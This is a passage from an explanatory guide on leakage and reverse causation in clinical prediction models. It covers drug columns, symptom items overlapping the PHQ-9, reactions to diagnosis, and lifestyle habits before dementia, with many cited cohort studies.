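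Analysts can rarely choose such a cut-off in cohort and survey data, so they have to decide column by column. For tests, it helps to separate the result from the fact that someone ordered it. If everyone at a check-up has an HbA1c measurement, the value reflects the patient's blood sugar and not the doctor's suspicions. If only a fifth of people have one, whether the value is missing is informative too. Datta and colleagues found that more frequent blood-pressure readings raised the predicted risk of hypertension, whatever the readings were. Filling the gaps with an average does not remove this information, because a model can still identify untested patients by the repeated value. It is safer to use only tests that everyone received, or to accept that the model will work only where doctors order tests in the same way. Procedures have no result to use instead, and a record that someone had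 a chest scan can reveal that a doctor suspected heart disease.

### Deciding drug by drug

For a drug, the analyst first lists everything doctors prescribe it for, preferably with a pharmacist's help. The analyst should also identify its brand names and combination tablets, because removing lisinopril but keeping a tablet that combines it with hydrochlorothiazide removes little of the leakage. The drug is unlikely to be a post-diagnostic marker if the outcome is not among its uses, but if the outcome is its only use, nearly everyone who takes it already has the condition.

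The next question is whether a person can start the drug before the diagnosis and, if so, how the drug relates to the condition. The drug may cause the condition, treat an early symptom of it, or treat another disease that makes the condition more likely. The table shows the answers to these questions for the invented diabetes model, which predicts new type 2 diabetes after a check-up on 1 March 2024.

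| Drug | Why doctors prescribe it | Why someone might take it before a diabetes diagnosis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Diabetes | Rarely happens | Exclude users from the cohort |
| Metformin | Type 2 diabetes; also polycystic ovary syndrome | The other condition | Exclude users unless the record gives another reason |
| Prednisolone (a steroid) | Asthma, arthritis and other inflammation | The inflammation; the drug then raises blood sugar | Keep |
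| Thrush treatment | Yeast infection | Undiagnosed high blood sugar encourages the infection | Keep to find undiagnosed diabetes; drop to predict it in healthy people |
| Statin | High cholesterol or a high risk of heart disease | The cholesterol | Keep if the prescription predates the check-up; drop if it has no date |

Doctors prescribe statins to many people because they have diabetes, so in a survey without dates, statin use partly reflects the diagnosis and is a leak. In a cohort of people who did not have diabetes at the check-up, statin use at that check-up is a fair predictor because it cannot be a result of the diagnosis.

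Excluding patients who already take a drug for the outcome corrects the label as well as the predictors, whereas deleting the drug's column leaves those patients in the data. If Ye and colleagues had only deleted the five blood-pressure drugs from the predictors, treated patients without a diagnosis code would still have become "new" cases when someone entered the code. The model could still have found many of them, because its other inputs included the total number of prescriptions and the number of outpatient visits. The AUROC would probably have fallen, but it would still have partly measured how well the model detects people already on treatment. A clinic can apply the same exclusion by checking a patient's medicines before it runs the model.

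Excluding everyone who takes a drug can remove too many people when the drug has several uses. A hypertension study that excludes everyone on lisinopril also loses people who take it for heart failure, so the resulting model does not cover them. If the records give the reason for each prescription, the analyst can exclude only the people treated for hypertension. Otherwise, a narrower model is better than one with leakage, as long as its description states who was left out. Dropping the medication column is enough only when the cohort has no prevalent cases or when nobody can identify them, as in a survey that asks about medicines but not about dates.

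### What is lost by dropping every drug

Some analysts avoid these decisions by deleting all medicines. That is defensible for an undated survey, but in dated records it discards legitimate information, and cardiovascular risk scores are the standard example. Someone with a systolic pressure of 130 on treatment has usually had a higher pressure for years, and has a higher risk of a heart attack or stroke than someone whose pressure is 130 without treatment. The Framingham risk score therefore gives systolic pressure a larger weight in people who take blood-pressure drugs. Lisinopril leaks in a model of new hypertension, but it is a good predictor here because the outcome is a later heart attack or stroke. The larger weight reflects the high pressure that led the doctor to prescribe the drugs, not harm from the drugs themselves.

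Steroids are legitimate predictors in a diabetes model because they can cause the disease. They make the liver release more glucose and the body respond less to insulin. The British QDiabetes score includes regular steroid tablets among its predictors. A model without them would give the same risk to two otherwise identical patients even if one had taken prednisolone for a year.

In the Maine study, privacy rules hid all mental-health diagnoses from Ye and colleagues, so prescriptions were the only trace of depression in the data. Among people with no other chronic disease, those on treatment for depression developed hypertension at about twice the rate of the others. Among people with other chronic diseases, the difference was only about 10%. Depression itself may raise blood pressure, or the drugs may; earlier cohort studies had linked tricyclics, an older group of antidepressants, with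 hypertension. The data cannot separate the two explanations, but this does not matter for prediction, because doctors do not prescribe antidepressants for high blood pressure and the prescription comes before the diagnosis.

The accuracy these drugs add varies with the outcome. In Zheng and colleagues' study of US veterans, prescriptions clearly improved the prediction of pancreatic cancer. In the Australian cohort, a model with six variables did almost as well as one with all 25, and the leading predictors were age, body mass index and how much the men used health services. An analyst can measure the gain by fitting the model once with no drugs and once with only the drugs kept after the review. If the results are close, the model without drugs is easier to defend.

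## Feelings and symptoms

An analyst can look up what a drug is used for, but low mood or poor sleep can have almost any cause. Researchers still ask about mood, worry, fatigue, sleep, pain and self-rated health in cohorts and surveys, because the answers are cheap to collect and help predict many diseases. These answers can be consequences of the outcome in three ways, and each needs its own test.

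| How the answer follows the outcome | Example | Test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an item of the questionnaire that defines the outcome | Trouble sleeping, when the label is a depression score | Compare its wording with every item; rescore the label without the matching item and refit | Drop the answer, or keep it and use the rescored label |
| It is an early sign of the disease | Low mood a few years before a diagnosis of dementia | Compare answers given long before the diagnosis with answers given shortly before it | Keep it to find undiagnosed disease; drop it, or use only old answers, to predict disease in people who are still well |
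| It is a reaction to being told the diagnosis | Poor self-rated health in people who know they have diabetes | Compare people who know about their disease with people whose disease only the study's own tests revealed | Remove people already diagnosed at the prediction time; if the data do not identify them, drop the answer |

The same answer can belong in different rows, depending on what the model predicts and when the patient gave the answer. The tiredness that the 52-year-old woman reported in January 2024 is an early sign in the diabetes model. In a model that predicts a depression score, it would be one of the items that make up the label. If she had first mentioned it in October, after her diabetes diagnosis, it might have been a reaction to the news.

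### Reactions to a diagnosis

Surveys that take blood or measure blood pressure can distinguish a reaction to the diagnosis from an effect of the disease, because they find people who are ill without knowing it. In *Diagnosed but Not Undiagnosed Diabetes Is Associated with Depression in Rural Areas*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2016) gave the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, to 11,531 adults aged 35 or over. Depression was more common in people with diagnosed diabetes than in people without diabetes, but undiagnosed diabetes was not associated with depression. If high blood sugar alone lowered mood, depression should also have been more common in people with undiagnosed diabetes.

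Self-rated health follows a similar pattern. In a Norwegian survey of 33,734 people aged 40 to 70, Jørgensen, Langhammer and colleagues (2014) found that people who knew they had diabetes, hypertension or an underactive thyroid rated their health worse than people without these conditions (*Is there an association between disease ignorance and self-rated health*). *Association Between Awareness of Hypertension and Health-Related Quality of Life*, from rural northwest China, compares people who knew they had hypertension with people who had it but did not know. The median score for physical quality of life was 48.2 in those who knew and 53.3 in those who did not, and the medians for mental quality of life were 50.7 and 51.7.

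A weakness of these comparisons is that the two groups differ in more than knowledge of the disease. People with a known disease have often had it for longer, and people who feel unwell see doctors more often and so get tested more. In *Stressful life events and current psychological distress are associated with self-reported hypertension*, a survey of 1,484 people, distress was associated with self-reported but not with true hypertension. This could be because knowing the diagnosis causes distress or because distressed people get tested more. Either way, if the label is "a doctor has told me that I have high blood pressure", distress will predict it for reasons that have little to do with blood pressure.

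Depressive symptoms can also precede a diabetes diagnosis, so they are not always a reaction to it. *Glucose status and depressive symptoms*, a study of elderly people in northwest Finland, found depressive symptoms in 2.7% of people with normal glucose, about 8% of those in the prediabetic range, 9% to 10% of those in the diabetic range and 13.0% of those with known diabetes. Much of the rise therefore comes before any diagnosis, although the groups were small. *Risk for High Depressive Symptoms in Diagnosed and Previously Undetected Diabetes*, a German study with five years of follow-up, found no significant link between diagnosed diabetes and later depressive symptoms, though its estimate of about a 20% higher risk agrees with a meta-analysis of 11 studies.

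For diabetes, the leak through mood is small, far smaller than the leak through insulin. Even if the Finnish analyst compared only people with known diabetes and people with normal glucose, a yes/no column for depressive symptoms would have an AUROC of about 0.55.

Lu, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical diagnosis of mental disorders immediately before and after cancer diagnosis*, used Swedish registers to compare cancer patients (304,118, according to CancerNetwork) with matched people who did not have cancer (3,041,174). They tracked first hospital diagnoses of depression, anxiety and three other mental disorders. Psychiatric News (2016) reported that the rate among the patients was 1.1 times the comparison rate ten months before the cancer diagnosis and 6.7 times in the first week after it. The ratio fell quickly but was still raised ten years later. In Denmark, University of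 Copenhagen's *Cancer patients are far more likely to develop mental disorder diagnoses* (2026) also reports a higher risk, fivefold in the first year, counting disorders that led to a hospital stay or a prescription.

A curve like the Swedish one is the best test when the data have dates. The jump in the week after the diagnosis can only be a reaction. The slow rise before it is harder to interpret, because the tumour, the scans and the waiting may all affect mood. *Mental disorders around cancer diagnosis and increased hospital admission rate* describes the diagnostic work-up as highly stressful, so a reaction can start before the diagnosis. Excluding patients already diagnosed at the prediction time does not remove this early reaction, but a gap of a year would.

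In *The relationship between affective symptoms and hypertension*, Tikhonoff, Hardy and colleagues (2016) used repeated measures of anxiety and depression over two decades, from 1,683 members of a British cohort born in 1946, to study how symptoms changed after people learned that they had hypertension. This design suits cohorts with several waves. An analyst with one undated survey can't do this and should drop the symptom answers or exclude everyone with a known diagnosis, as in the NHANES diabetes example.

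### Early signs

Dementia damages the brain for years before diagnosis, and low mood may be one of its first effects. The review *Depression—an underrecognized target for prevention of dementia in Alzheimer's disease* describes a cohort followed for 28 years, in which depressive symptoms late in the study predicted dementia but early symptoms did not. If depression caused dementia over decades, the early symptoms should have predicted it too.

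*20‐year depressive symptoms, dementia, and structural neuropathology in older women* partly supports this reading. The women reported their depressive symptoms up to 19 times in 21 years, and those whose symptoms emerged during the study had the highest incidence of dementia. But women with mild, stable symptoms from the start, who more often had a history of depression, were also at higher risk than women with almost no symptoms. The review cites work in which depressive symptoms predicted Alzheimer's dementia even when they began more than 25 years before the memory problems. Depression may well be both an early sign of dementia and a risk factor for it.

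An analyst can repeat the test by fitting the model on answers from several waves, say two, five and ten years before outcomes start to count. If mood predicts the outcome at two years but hardly at all at ten, it is mostly an early sign of the disease. As with tiredness in the diabetes model, a memory clinic looking for undiagnosed cases can keep mood as a predictor, but a prevention trial should use only answers from the early waves.

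### The nine items of the PHQ-9

Self-reports cause the most trouble when the outcome is depression, because the usual label is itself a set of self-reports. The PHQ-9 asks how often the person has had each of nine problems in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. A total of 5 or more counts as at least mild depressive symptoms, and 10 or more as at least moderate. Most cohorts also include variables that nearly duplicate several of these items under other names.

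| PHQ-9 item | Close copies | Related but less direct |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | Loss of interest, from another scale | Hobbies, social contact |
| Feeling down or hopeless | Low mood, feeling "fed-up" | Neuroticism score, life satisfaction |
| Sleeping badly or too much | Insomnia, trouble sleeping | Hours of sleep, sleeping pills |
| Tiredness | Fatigue, lack of energy | Daytime sleepiness |
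| Poor appetite or overeating | Change in appetite | Calorie intake, recent weight change |
| Feeling bad about oneself | Guilt, worthlessness | Self-esteem score |
| Trouble concentrating | Reported concentration problems | Memory and reaction-time tests |
| Moving slowly or being restless | Restlessness | Step counts, walking pace |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | Suicidal thoughts | Past self-harm |

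Pain, worry and self-rated health match none of the nine items, so they pass this check, though they may fail a later one.

How closely a predictor copies an outcome item depends on its wording. Participants in UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British volunteers, answer one question about trouble falling asleep or waking in the night and another about total hours slept in 24 hours, according to *Clinical and genotypic analysis in determining dystonia non-motor phenotypic heterogeneity*. The insomnia question is almost the same as the PHQ-9 sleep item. Hours of sleep is a looser match, since someone who sleeps six hours and feels fine would score zero on the PHQ-9.

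Whether a symptom score leaks the label also depends on when it is measured. A PHQ-9 total of 4 today is a legitimate predictor of a total above 10 in five years, just as baseline glucose is a legitimate predictor of later diabetes.

### Sleep questions and a depression score

*Interpretable machine learning for depression symptom classification in NHANES* (Salimi, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's performance can depend on predictors that overlap with one item of the outcome score. The study used 37,959 participants in the US survey and counted a PHQ-9 total of 5 or more as a case, which gave 9,402 cases. The PHQ-9 includes an item on sleep, and three of the eight predictors were hours of sleep, trouble sleeping and daytime sleepiness. The other five were age, sex, education, calorie intake and fat intake. The AUROC was 0.726 with all eight predictors and 0.611 without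 the three sleep variables.

Trouble sleeping accounted for most of the predictive performance. Among cases, 46.6% reported it, compared with 18.3% of non-cases, so this predictor alone gives an AUROC of 0.64. The five predictors unrelated to sleep had a lower AUROC even when combined.

The drop may mean that the model was circular. The PHQ-9 gives up to three points for poor sleep and three for tiredness, and the study's cut-off was five. Someone who sleeps badly and feels tired nearly every day scores six, and so counts as a case without reporting any sadness or loss of interest. If so, the sleep questions predict the label because they ask about symptoms that also count towards the PHQ-9 score.

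Poor sleep may instead be a useful signal of depression that is easy to collect. The NHANES question asks whether a person has ever told a doctor or other health professional about trouble sleeping, whereas the PHQ-9 item covers only the past two weeks. Salimi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of prospective studies in which insomnia more than doubled the risk of later depression. A health service that already asks about sleep but never about mood would learn something about depression from the answer.

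When the cut-off is raised to 10 points, the sleep and tiredness items can no longer make someone a case by themselves, yet the AUROC rose to 0.779. This counts only a little against pure circularity, because severe cases are easier to rank and the two items can still supply six of the ten points. A direct test would leave both items out of the total, choose a new cut-off and refit the model. The researchers used only the total score, so their results do not show how much of the 0.115 would remain.

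In *Prediction of depressive symptoms severity based on sleep quality*, Olfati, Samea and colleagues (2024) deleted two sleep questions from a 14-item depression score, then predicted the score from a 19-question sleep questionnaire. In 1,101 young American adults, the predicted and actual scores still correlated at r = 0.43 (r is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none). The result held in two other datasets, of 378 and 334 people. Some overlap probably remained, because the sleep questionnaire also asks whether the person has had enough enthusiasm to get things done, but shared sleep questions cannot fully explain the link.

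The sleep questions can stay if the aim is to predict who would score 5 or more on the PHQ-9. Anyone who wants to claim that sleep predicts depression should first remove the shared items from the score. A clinic should also ask whether it needs the model, since only 41% of the people it flagged were cases, and the full PHQ-9 has nine questions, one more than the model's eight predictors.

The paper also reports an AUROC of 1.000, but this came from selecting people who were easy to classify. For training, the researchers built a sample of 5,000 people, half of them cases. They took only people who scored above 5 or below 3, then kept the records that were easiest for a preliminary model to classify. On a held-out part of this sample, the final model was almost perfect. On the whole survey, with the same eight columns and a PHQ-9 label, its AUROC fell to 0.726. A leaking column would still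 have predicted the label in the whole survey, because the sleep answers and the label were both still there. The researchers also resampled each group back to 2,500 before splitting the data, which may have put copies of some people on both sides of the split.

### Overlap that remains after the items are gone

Worry is not a PHQ-9 item, but people who worry a lot also tend to have low mood, and questionnaires about worry and low mood contain similar questions. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, measured the overlap in 6,395 students at one Chinese university. The label was a high score on a 20-item depression scale. They excluded that scale and the depression part of a 90-item symptom checklist from the predictors.

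Logistic regression on the remaining predictors had AUROCs of 0.844 and 0.832 in two test groups, compared with about 0.53 for age and sex alone. The anxiety scale had the strongest correlation with the depression score (0.60), but removing it lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03 because the other questionnaires held much of the same information. Removing overlapping scales one at a time can therefore make each of them seem unimportant.

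This is not leakage by the availability definition, because the students' answers about worry were not used to compute the label and would be available when the model is used. But the model needs 126 questions to predict the result of a 20-question depression scale, and the researchers say the model is no substitute for the scale.

### The same interview as predictor and outcome

Psychologists knew about this problem long before machine learning and call it criterion contamination, meaning that a predictor and the outcome score come from the same information. The autism models are an example, because their inputs were the answers used to assign the label. Language models that read interviews have made the problem common again, because a transcript can contain the whole diagnostic procedure.

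In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of criterion contamination with 110 people recruited at a university. In one session, each person gave a life-history interview about education, relationships, health and coping, then a diagnostic interview with ten yes/no questions about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. The score to predict was the number of symptoms present in the diagnostic interview. Language models read one transcript or the other and judged which symptoms the person had. The researchers call it a "Mirror" evaluation when the model reads the diagnostic interview. As an independent check, everyone had also filled in the PHQ-9, and the models received its questions for that comparison. The table gives the correlations for GPT-4 Turbo.

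| Transcript that the model read | Correlation with the diagnostic interview score | Correlation with the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic interview | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Life-history interview | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The diagnostic interview's advantage of 0.33 disappeared against the independent questionnaire. This is to be expected, because the interviewer's score correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58, and a model that copied the interviewer perfectly would have done no better. Li, Hussain and colleagues conclude that a Mirror evaluation measures reliability, meaning how well the model agrees with the interviewer as a second rater. It provides little evidence of whether the model can recognise depression from anything else.

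The life-history interview partly overlapped with the criterion because it included questions about sleep and eating. Leaving out the sleep symptom lowered the correlation by about 0.04, and leaving out appetite made almost no difference. The sample is a more serious limit. It was small, was recruited on a campus, and probably included few severely depressed people.

The other two models, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 70B, gave similar results. All three date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old as of December 2026. A current model would probably get more out of the life-history interview, but it has little room to improve on the diagnostic interview because the person has already answered the question there.

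### The case for keeping symptoms

Some models should still include symptoms. A doctor who suspects depression asks about sleep, appetite and energy, and a diagnostic model needs the same information. Models meant to find undiagnosed diabetes or cancer need symptoms too. The label should come from a source separate from those symptoms, such as the clinical assessments of the Polish toddlers in the autism example.

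Some models of this kind also work in new samples. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, started with 76 variables on 366 hospital patients with depression and reduced them to five: neuroticism, extraversion, global functioning (a rating of how well a person copes with daily life), physical complaints, and emotional abuse in childhood. In nine other samples totaling more than 2,600 people, the model's predictions correlated with depression severity at 0.60 overall. The correlation ranged from 0.48 in a general-population sample, where only two of the five predictors were available, to 0.73 in patients at the original hospital.

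The model generalised across clinics, which is good evidence that the pattern is stable but does not rule out overlap with the label. Physical complaints and daily functioning get worse when depression does, and questionnaires on neuroticism ask about low mood. The same overlap is present at any clinic that uses these questionnaires. The model did still generalise without neuroticism and functioning. The main results were also cross-sectional, so they show how ill people were at the time, not how ill they would be later. When the model was used to predict severity after treatment, the correlation fell to 0.50 overall and to 0.20 at an outpatient clinic where treatment lasted 20 months on average.

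### Mood and sleep measured before chronic pain

A prospective cohort gives a stricter test because participants answer the questions before the outcome is measured. In *A prognostic risk score for development and spread of chronic pain*, Tanguay-Sabourin, Fillingim and colleagues (2023) used data from 493,211 UK Biobank participants, 48,079 of whom returned for a second visit about nine years after the first. They criticised earlier studies as circular for predicting pain from pain measurements or attitudes to pain. Their 99 predictors included mood, sleep, personality, body measurements and occupation, but no questions about pain.

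The model was trained on people who did not return, to predict how many parts of the body hurt at the first visit, and tested on those who did. Mood was the strongest group of predictors, followed by neuroticism and sleep. The model was then reduced to six yes/no items, including sleeplessness, tiredness, feeling fed-up and a body mass index above 30. The table gives the range of AUROCs for chronic pain in different parts of the body.

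| Cohort | Pain at the same visit | Pain at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 0.66–0.79 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Northern Finland Birth Cohort | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.66 |

The difference between the columns is roughly what one would expect if part of the link at a single visit arises because pain harms sleep and mood. Nine years of unrelated events must also account for some of the difference. The follow-up figures are modest for most parts of the body and highest for pain all over the body (0.73), but a clinic that asked the same six questions today could expect to predict later pain about as accurately.

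The cohort does not prove that low mood causes pain. The researchers learned the weights from people who were already in pain, so the weights partly describe the effects of pain. They also tested models on participants who were free of pain at the first visit, as *The roles of neuroticism, genetic susceptibility, and amygdala structure* does for personality and later muscle and joint pain. But the UK Biobank question covers only pain in the last month that interfered with usual activities. Someone with years of back trouble and a good month would count as pain-free, and their poor sleep might be left over from the earlier pain. This is harmless for a risk score, since people with a history of pain are the most likely to have it again. A researcher looking for causes would also need to ask about past pain.

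## Lifestyle variables

People change how they eat, move, drink and smoke when they fall ill, often starting before diagnosis. A man with undiagnosed heart failure walks less because he gets out of breath, and after diagnosis he may give up cigarettes and salt. If a cohort study records his answers about these habits in either period, his answers partly reflect his illness.

Habits are prone to reverse causation, in which an effect of the disease looks like a risk factor for it. A change in habit before diagnosis is an early sign that a model may be able to use, while a change after diagnosis, usually made on medical advice, is a post-diagnostic marker. Dementia is a good disease for studying this because it develops for a decade or more before diagnosis, and several cohorts have followed people for longer than that.

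### Dementia in the Million Women Study

The Million Women Study recruited women at breast-screening centres in England and Scotland between 1996 and 2001. *Body mass index, diet, physical inactivity, and the incidence of dementia* (Floud, Simpson and colleagues, 2020) reports on 1,136,846 of them, aged 56 on average, who were followed until 2017. A woman counted as a case once a hospital record mentioned dementia. The paper gives separate results for dementia first recorded under 5, 5 to 9, 10 to 14, and 15 or more years after the questionnaire, and the table shows the first and last of these periods. A rate ratio of 2 means that the rate of dementia was twice that of the comparison group. Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.

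| Characteristic | Comparison group | Rate ratio, under 5 years | Rate ratio, 15 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI under 20 | BMI 20 to 24.9 | 2.93 | 1.17 |
| Lowest fifth of calorie intake | The other four fifths | 1.75 | 1.03 |
| Exercise less than once a week | Once a week or more | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| BMI 30 or more | BMI 20 to 24.9 | 0.65 | 1.21 |

Early dementia makes people eat less, lose weight and drop activities, so many women diagnosed within five years of the questionnaire had probably already become thinner and less active when they filled it in. The excess risk shrinks as those women leave the comparison. Obesity is associated with a lower risk of dementia in the first five years and a higher risk later, so a model's predictions for obese women would depend on which period it was trained on. Floud and colleagues think the later association is probably causal, because obesity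 was associated with more vascular dementia (1.41) but not more Alzheimer's disease (1.01), and is known to raise blood pressure and the risk of stroke.

An association can also fade because habits change for ordinary reasons and a 15-year-old answer is out of date. This explanation fits weight poorly. In a sample of these women, BMI from the first questionnaire correlated at 0.95 with BMI measured about a decade later, and the association with obesity grew over time instead of fading. Diet and exercise are less stable, so ordinary changes in habits may explain some of the decline in their associations.

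Dating dementia from hospital records also makes the intervals look longer than they were. Among women with available general practice records, the median time from the first mention of dementia in those records to a hospital record was four years. Some women in the "under 5 years" column may therefore already have had a diagnosis from their family doctor when they described their diet and exercise. They would be prevalent cases, and their habits could be a response to the diagnosis.

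Self-rated health did not help identify the women with early disease. When the researchers included only the 480,606 women who rated their health as good or excellent, the short-term ratios became slightly more extreme.

### Physical and social activity

*Physical inactivity, cardiometabolic disease, and risk of dementia* (Singh-Manoux, Pentti and colleagues, 2019) pooled the individual records of 404,840 people from 19 cohorts. Their mean age at the start was 45.5, and 2,044 developed dementia. The hazard ratio for inactive people, which is similar to a rate ratio, was 1.40 in the first ten years and 1.01 from the tenth year on. As a check, the study also examined diseases that inactivity is known to promote. Inactive people consistently had more diabetes (1.42), coronary heart disease (1.24) and stroke (1.16), so the questionnaires were good enough to detect a real effect.

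Inactivity could still have a small effect on dementia risk. Diabetes, heart disease and stroke all raise the risk of dementia, and the researchers calculated that this indirect route alone should give inactive people a hazard ratio of 1.05 to 1.14. The 95% confidence interval for the long-term result is 0.89 to 1.14, which includes that whole range.

Repeated measurements show when physical activity begins to fall before a dementia diagnosis. London civil servants in the Whitehall II study, aged 35 to 55 at the start, reported their physical activity seven times between 1985 and 2013. *Physical activity, cognitive decline, and risk of dementia* (Sabia, Dugravot and colleagues, 2017) compared the 329 who developed dementia with the rest of the cohort. The two groups were equally active from 28 to 10 years before diagnosis. About nine years before diagnosis, those who developed dementia were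 doing 0.39 fewer hours of moderate or vigorous activity a week, and by diagnosis 1.03 fewer. People who met the recommended 2.5 hours a week at the start had the same risk of dementia as those who did not (hazard ratio 1.00).

Leisure activities show a similar pattern. In the same cohort, Sommerlad, Sabia and colleagues (2020), in *Leisure activity participation and risk of dementia*, scored participation in 13 pastimes, from gardening to visiting friends. The hazard ratio for dementia per standard deviation of extra participation was 0.92 when people answered an average of 18 years before the end of follow-up, 0.82 at 8.3 years and 0.68 at 4.4 years. Excluding people with less than five years of follow-up removed the association at every wave they tested. Average participation rose over ten years, perhaps because people retired, but those whose participation fell were more likely to develop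 dementia afterwards (hazard ratio 1.35 per standard deviation of decline). When the researchers instead grouped people by how their participation changed, such as rising or falling, the main analysis showed no association with dementia.

### Studies that still find a benefit

Whether exercise prevents dementia is an open question. *Physical Activity Over the Adult Life Course and Risk of Dementia* (Marino, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running cohort in Massachusetts. Among 1,943 people aged 45 to 64, the most active fifth had 41% less dementia than the least active fifth over a mean of 26 years. Among people aged 65 or over, the difference was 45%.

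Early disease may partly explain the later-life result, though the researchers think a mean follow-up of 14.5 years makes this less of a concern. The midlife result is harder to dismiss. The analysis did count diagnoses made soon after the examination, but few people in a group with a mean age of 54 develop dementia within ten years. The pooled study compared inactive people with active people, whereas in Framingham only the two most active fifths did better than the least active fifth. Both results could be true if only a lot of activity helps. The Framingham index also covers all 24 hours, including work, and the 41% has a wide confidence interval, from 12% to 60%.

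Ihira, Sawada and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Physical Activity and Risk of Disabling Dementia in Japan*, followed 43,896 people, 5,010 of whom developed dementia that required care. The most active quarter had about 25% less dementia than the least active, but this difference disappeared in both sexes when the researchers excluded cases from the first nine years of follow-up. Moderate or vigorous leisure-time exercise was still associated with 28% less dementia in men, though not in women. Education may explain some of the remaining association, since men with more schooling probably have more time for sport, and the main analysis did not adjust for education.

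*Physical activity may not be associated with long‐term risk of dementia* reports a hazard ratio of 0.97 for the most active third compared with the least active, over a median of 24.9 years. With only 208 cases, the confidence interval is wide (0.69 to 1.38) and doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

*Repeated measures of physical activity before dementia diagnosis in community-dwelling older adults* (Oveisgharan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on reverse causation. Its 972 participants, whose mean age was 80.5, wore a wrist sensor for several days every two years. The 286 who developed dementia were less active than matched controls only in the last 1.8 years before diagnosis. The first recording was not associated with dementia more than seven years later (hazard ratio 1.00), but a recording from the sixth year was (0.55).

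The researchers doubt that this is reverse causation, although it looks like it. If the disease were slowing people down, those who had mild cognitive impairment at the start should have become inactive faster than the others, and they did not. The researchers suggest that activity may instead help a damaged brain keep working in the final years before dementia. However, they had no biological markers of the disease, and mild cognitive impairment is a rough substitute. *Physical activity in preclinical Alzheimer disease*, an October 2026 review, treats low activity in later life as a possible exposure, a possible early consequence of disease, or both. An analyst building a prediction model does not need to settle this, because both explanations imply that activity is informative mainly near the diagnosis.

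### Former drinkers and former smokers

Moderate drinkers often appear to have less dementia than people who do not drink. *Alcohol Use and Risk of Dementia in Diverse Populations* (Topiwala, Levey and colleagues, 2026) examined this association in 559,559 US veterans and UK Biobank participants. Among the veterans, drinking declined with age in all drinkers, but it declined faster in those who later developed dementia. Based on answers about drinking given an average of four years before diagnosis, people who had 7 to 14 drinks a week had 13% less dementia than lighter drinkers. This apparent protection was absent when the answers came from nine years before diagnosis.

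Non-drinkers are a poor comparison group because some of them are "sick quitters", people who stopped drinking for their health. Topiwala and colleagues therefore compared everyone with light drinkers. They also used inherited variants that influence how much people drink, since disease cannot change these, and found that the risk of dementia rose steadily with alcohol. *Addressing common biases in the evaluation of lifetime alcohol consumption patterns* reports on a Spanish cohort of 30,211 people, with drinking histories going back to age 20. It used lifelong abstainers as the comparison group and found no difference in dementia among current drinkers (ratio 0.96).

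The category "former smoker" has the same defect. It includes people who quit in their thirties and people who quit last month because they were coughing blood. Zha, Sobue and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Smoking Status and Mortality From All Causes and Lung Cancer*, could separate these groups because the 98,747 adults in their Japanese cohort reported their smoking every five years and, if they had quit, gave their reasons. The table shows the risk of death in the five years after the second questionnaire, relative to people who had never smoked.

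| Smoking history | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|
| Former smoker at both questionnaires | 1.34 |
| Quit between the questionnaires, other reasons | 1.53 |
| Smoker at both questionnaires | 1.78 |
| Quit between the questionnaires because of illness | 3.54 |

Recent quitters as a group, including those who gave no reason for quitting, had a relative risk of 2.40. A model that includes recent quitting as a predictor would therefore predict a higher risk for a smoker who quits than for one who continues. That prediction is correct for this cohort, but using it to advise smokers would be a serious mistake.

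Illness is a common reason to stop smoking. Among men who had recently quit, 30% gave illness as their reason at the second questionnaire and 46% at the third. *Trends in health-related economic inactivity by smoking status in England, 2013–2025* reports that former smokers who had quit more recently were more likely to be out of work because of their health.

*Secular trends in smoking in relation to prevalent and incident smoking-related disease*, a Copenhagen study, found that 53.0% of healthy smokers quit over ten years, against 51.9% of smokers who already had a disease such as diabetes or asthma. The second figure excludes people who quit at diagnosis, because they were already former smokers when the study began. The similar rates therefore don't rule out an effect of diagnosis on smoking.

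People can become more or less active after a diagnosis. In a Korean study, *The Role of Cardiac Rehabilitation in Promoting Lifestyle Modification Among Cardiovascular Patients*, 38.8% of 10,441 inactive people had become more active after cardiovascular disease began. Some of them would have reported more exercise anyway, since people's answers vary from year to year. *It needs more than a myocardial infarction to start exercising* reports no change in 37 Swiss patients after a first coronary event, and in *Trajectories of self-reported physical activity and predictors*, some groups of British men became less active as their cardiovascular diagnoses accumulated. An analyst cannot correct for the change without knowing its direction, so undated exercise answers from people with a known diagnosis are best left out.

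### What early disease is worth to a prediction model

Singh-Manoux and colleagues also reported hazard ratios for five-year periods, which allow a rough estimate of how well inactivity alone ranks people. About 40.5% of the participants were inactive. If the hazard ratio for the first five years, 1.87, is treated as a ratio of risks, about 56% of the people who developed dementia in that period were inactive. The AUROC of a yes/no predictor is 0.5 plus half the difference between those shares, or 0.58.

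| Years from questionnaire to dementia | Hazard ratio for inactive people | Approximate AUROC of inactivity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 1.87 | 0.58 |
| 5 to 9 | 1.30 | 0.53 |
| 10 to 14 | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| 15 or more | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last two figures are no better than chance after accounting for the uncertainty in the hazard ratios. Repeated sensor recordings predict better than one questionnaire, but their performance also depends on timing. In the study of 80-year-olds, a model using up to three years of recordings had an AUROC of 0.61 for dementia in the next five years, and one using five years of recordings had an AUROC of 0.71.

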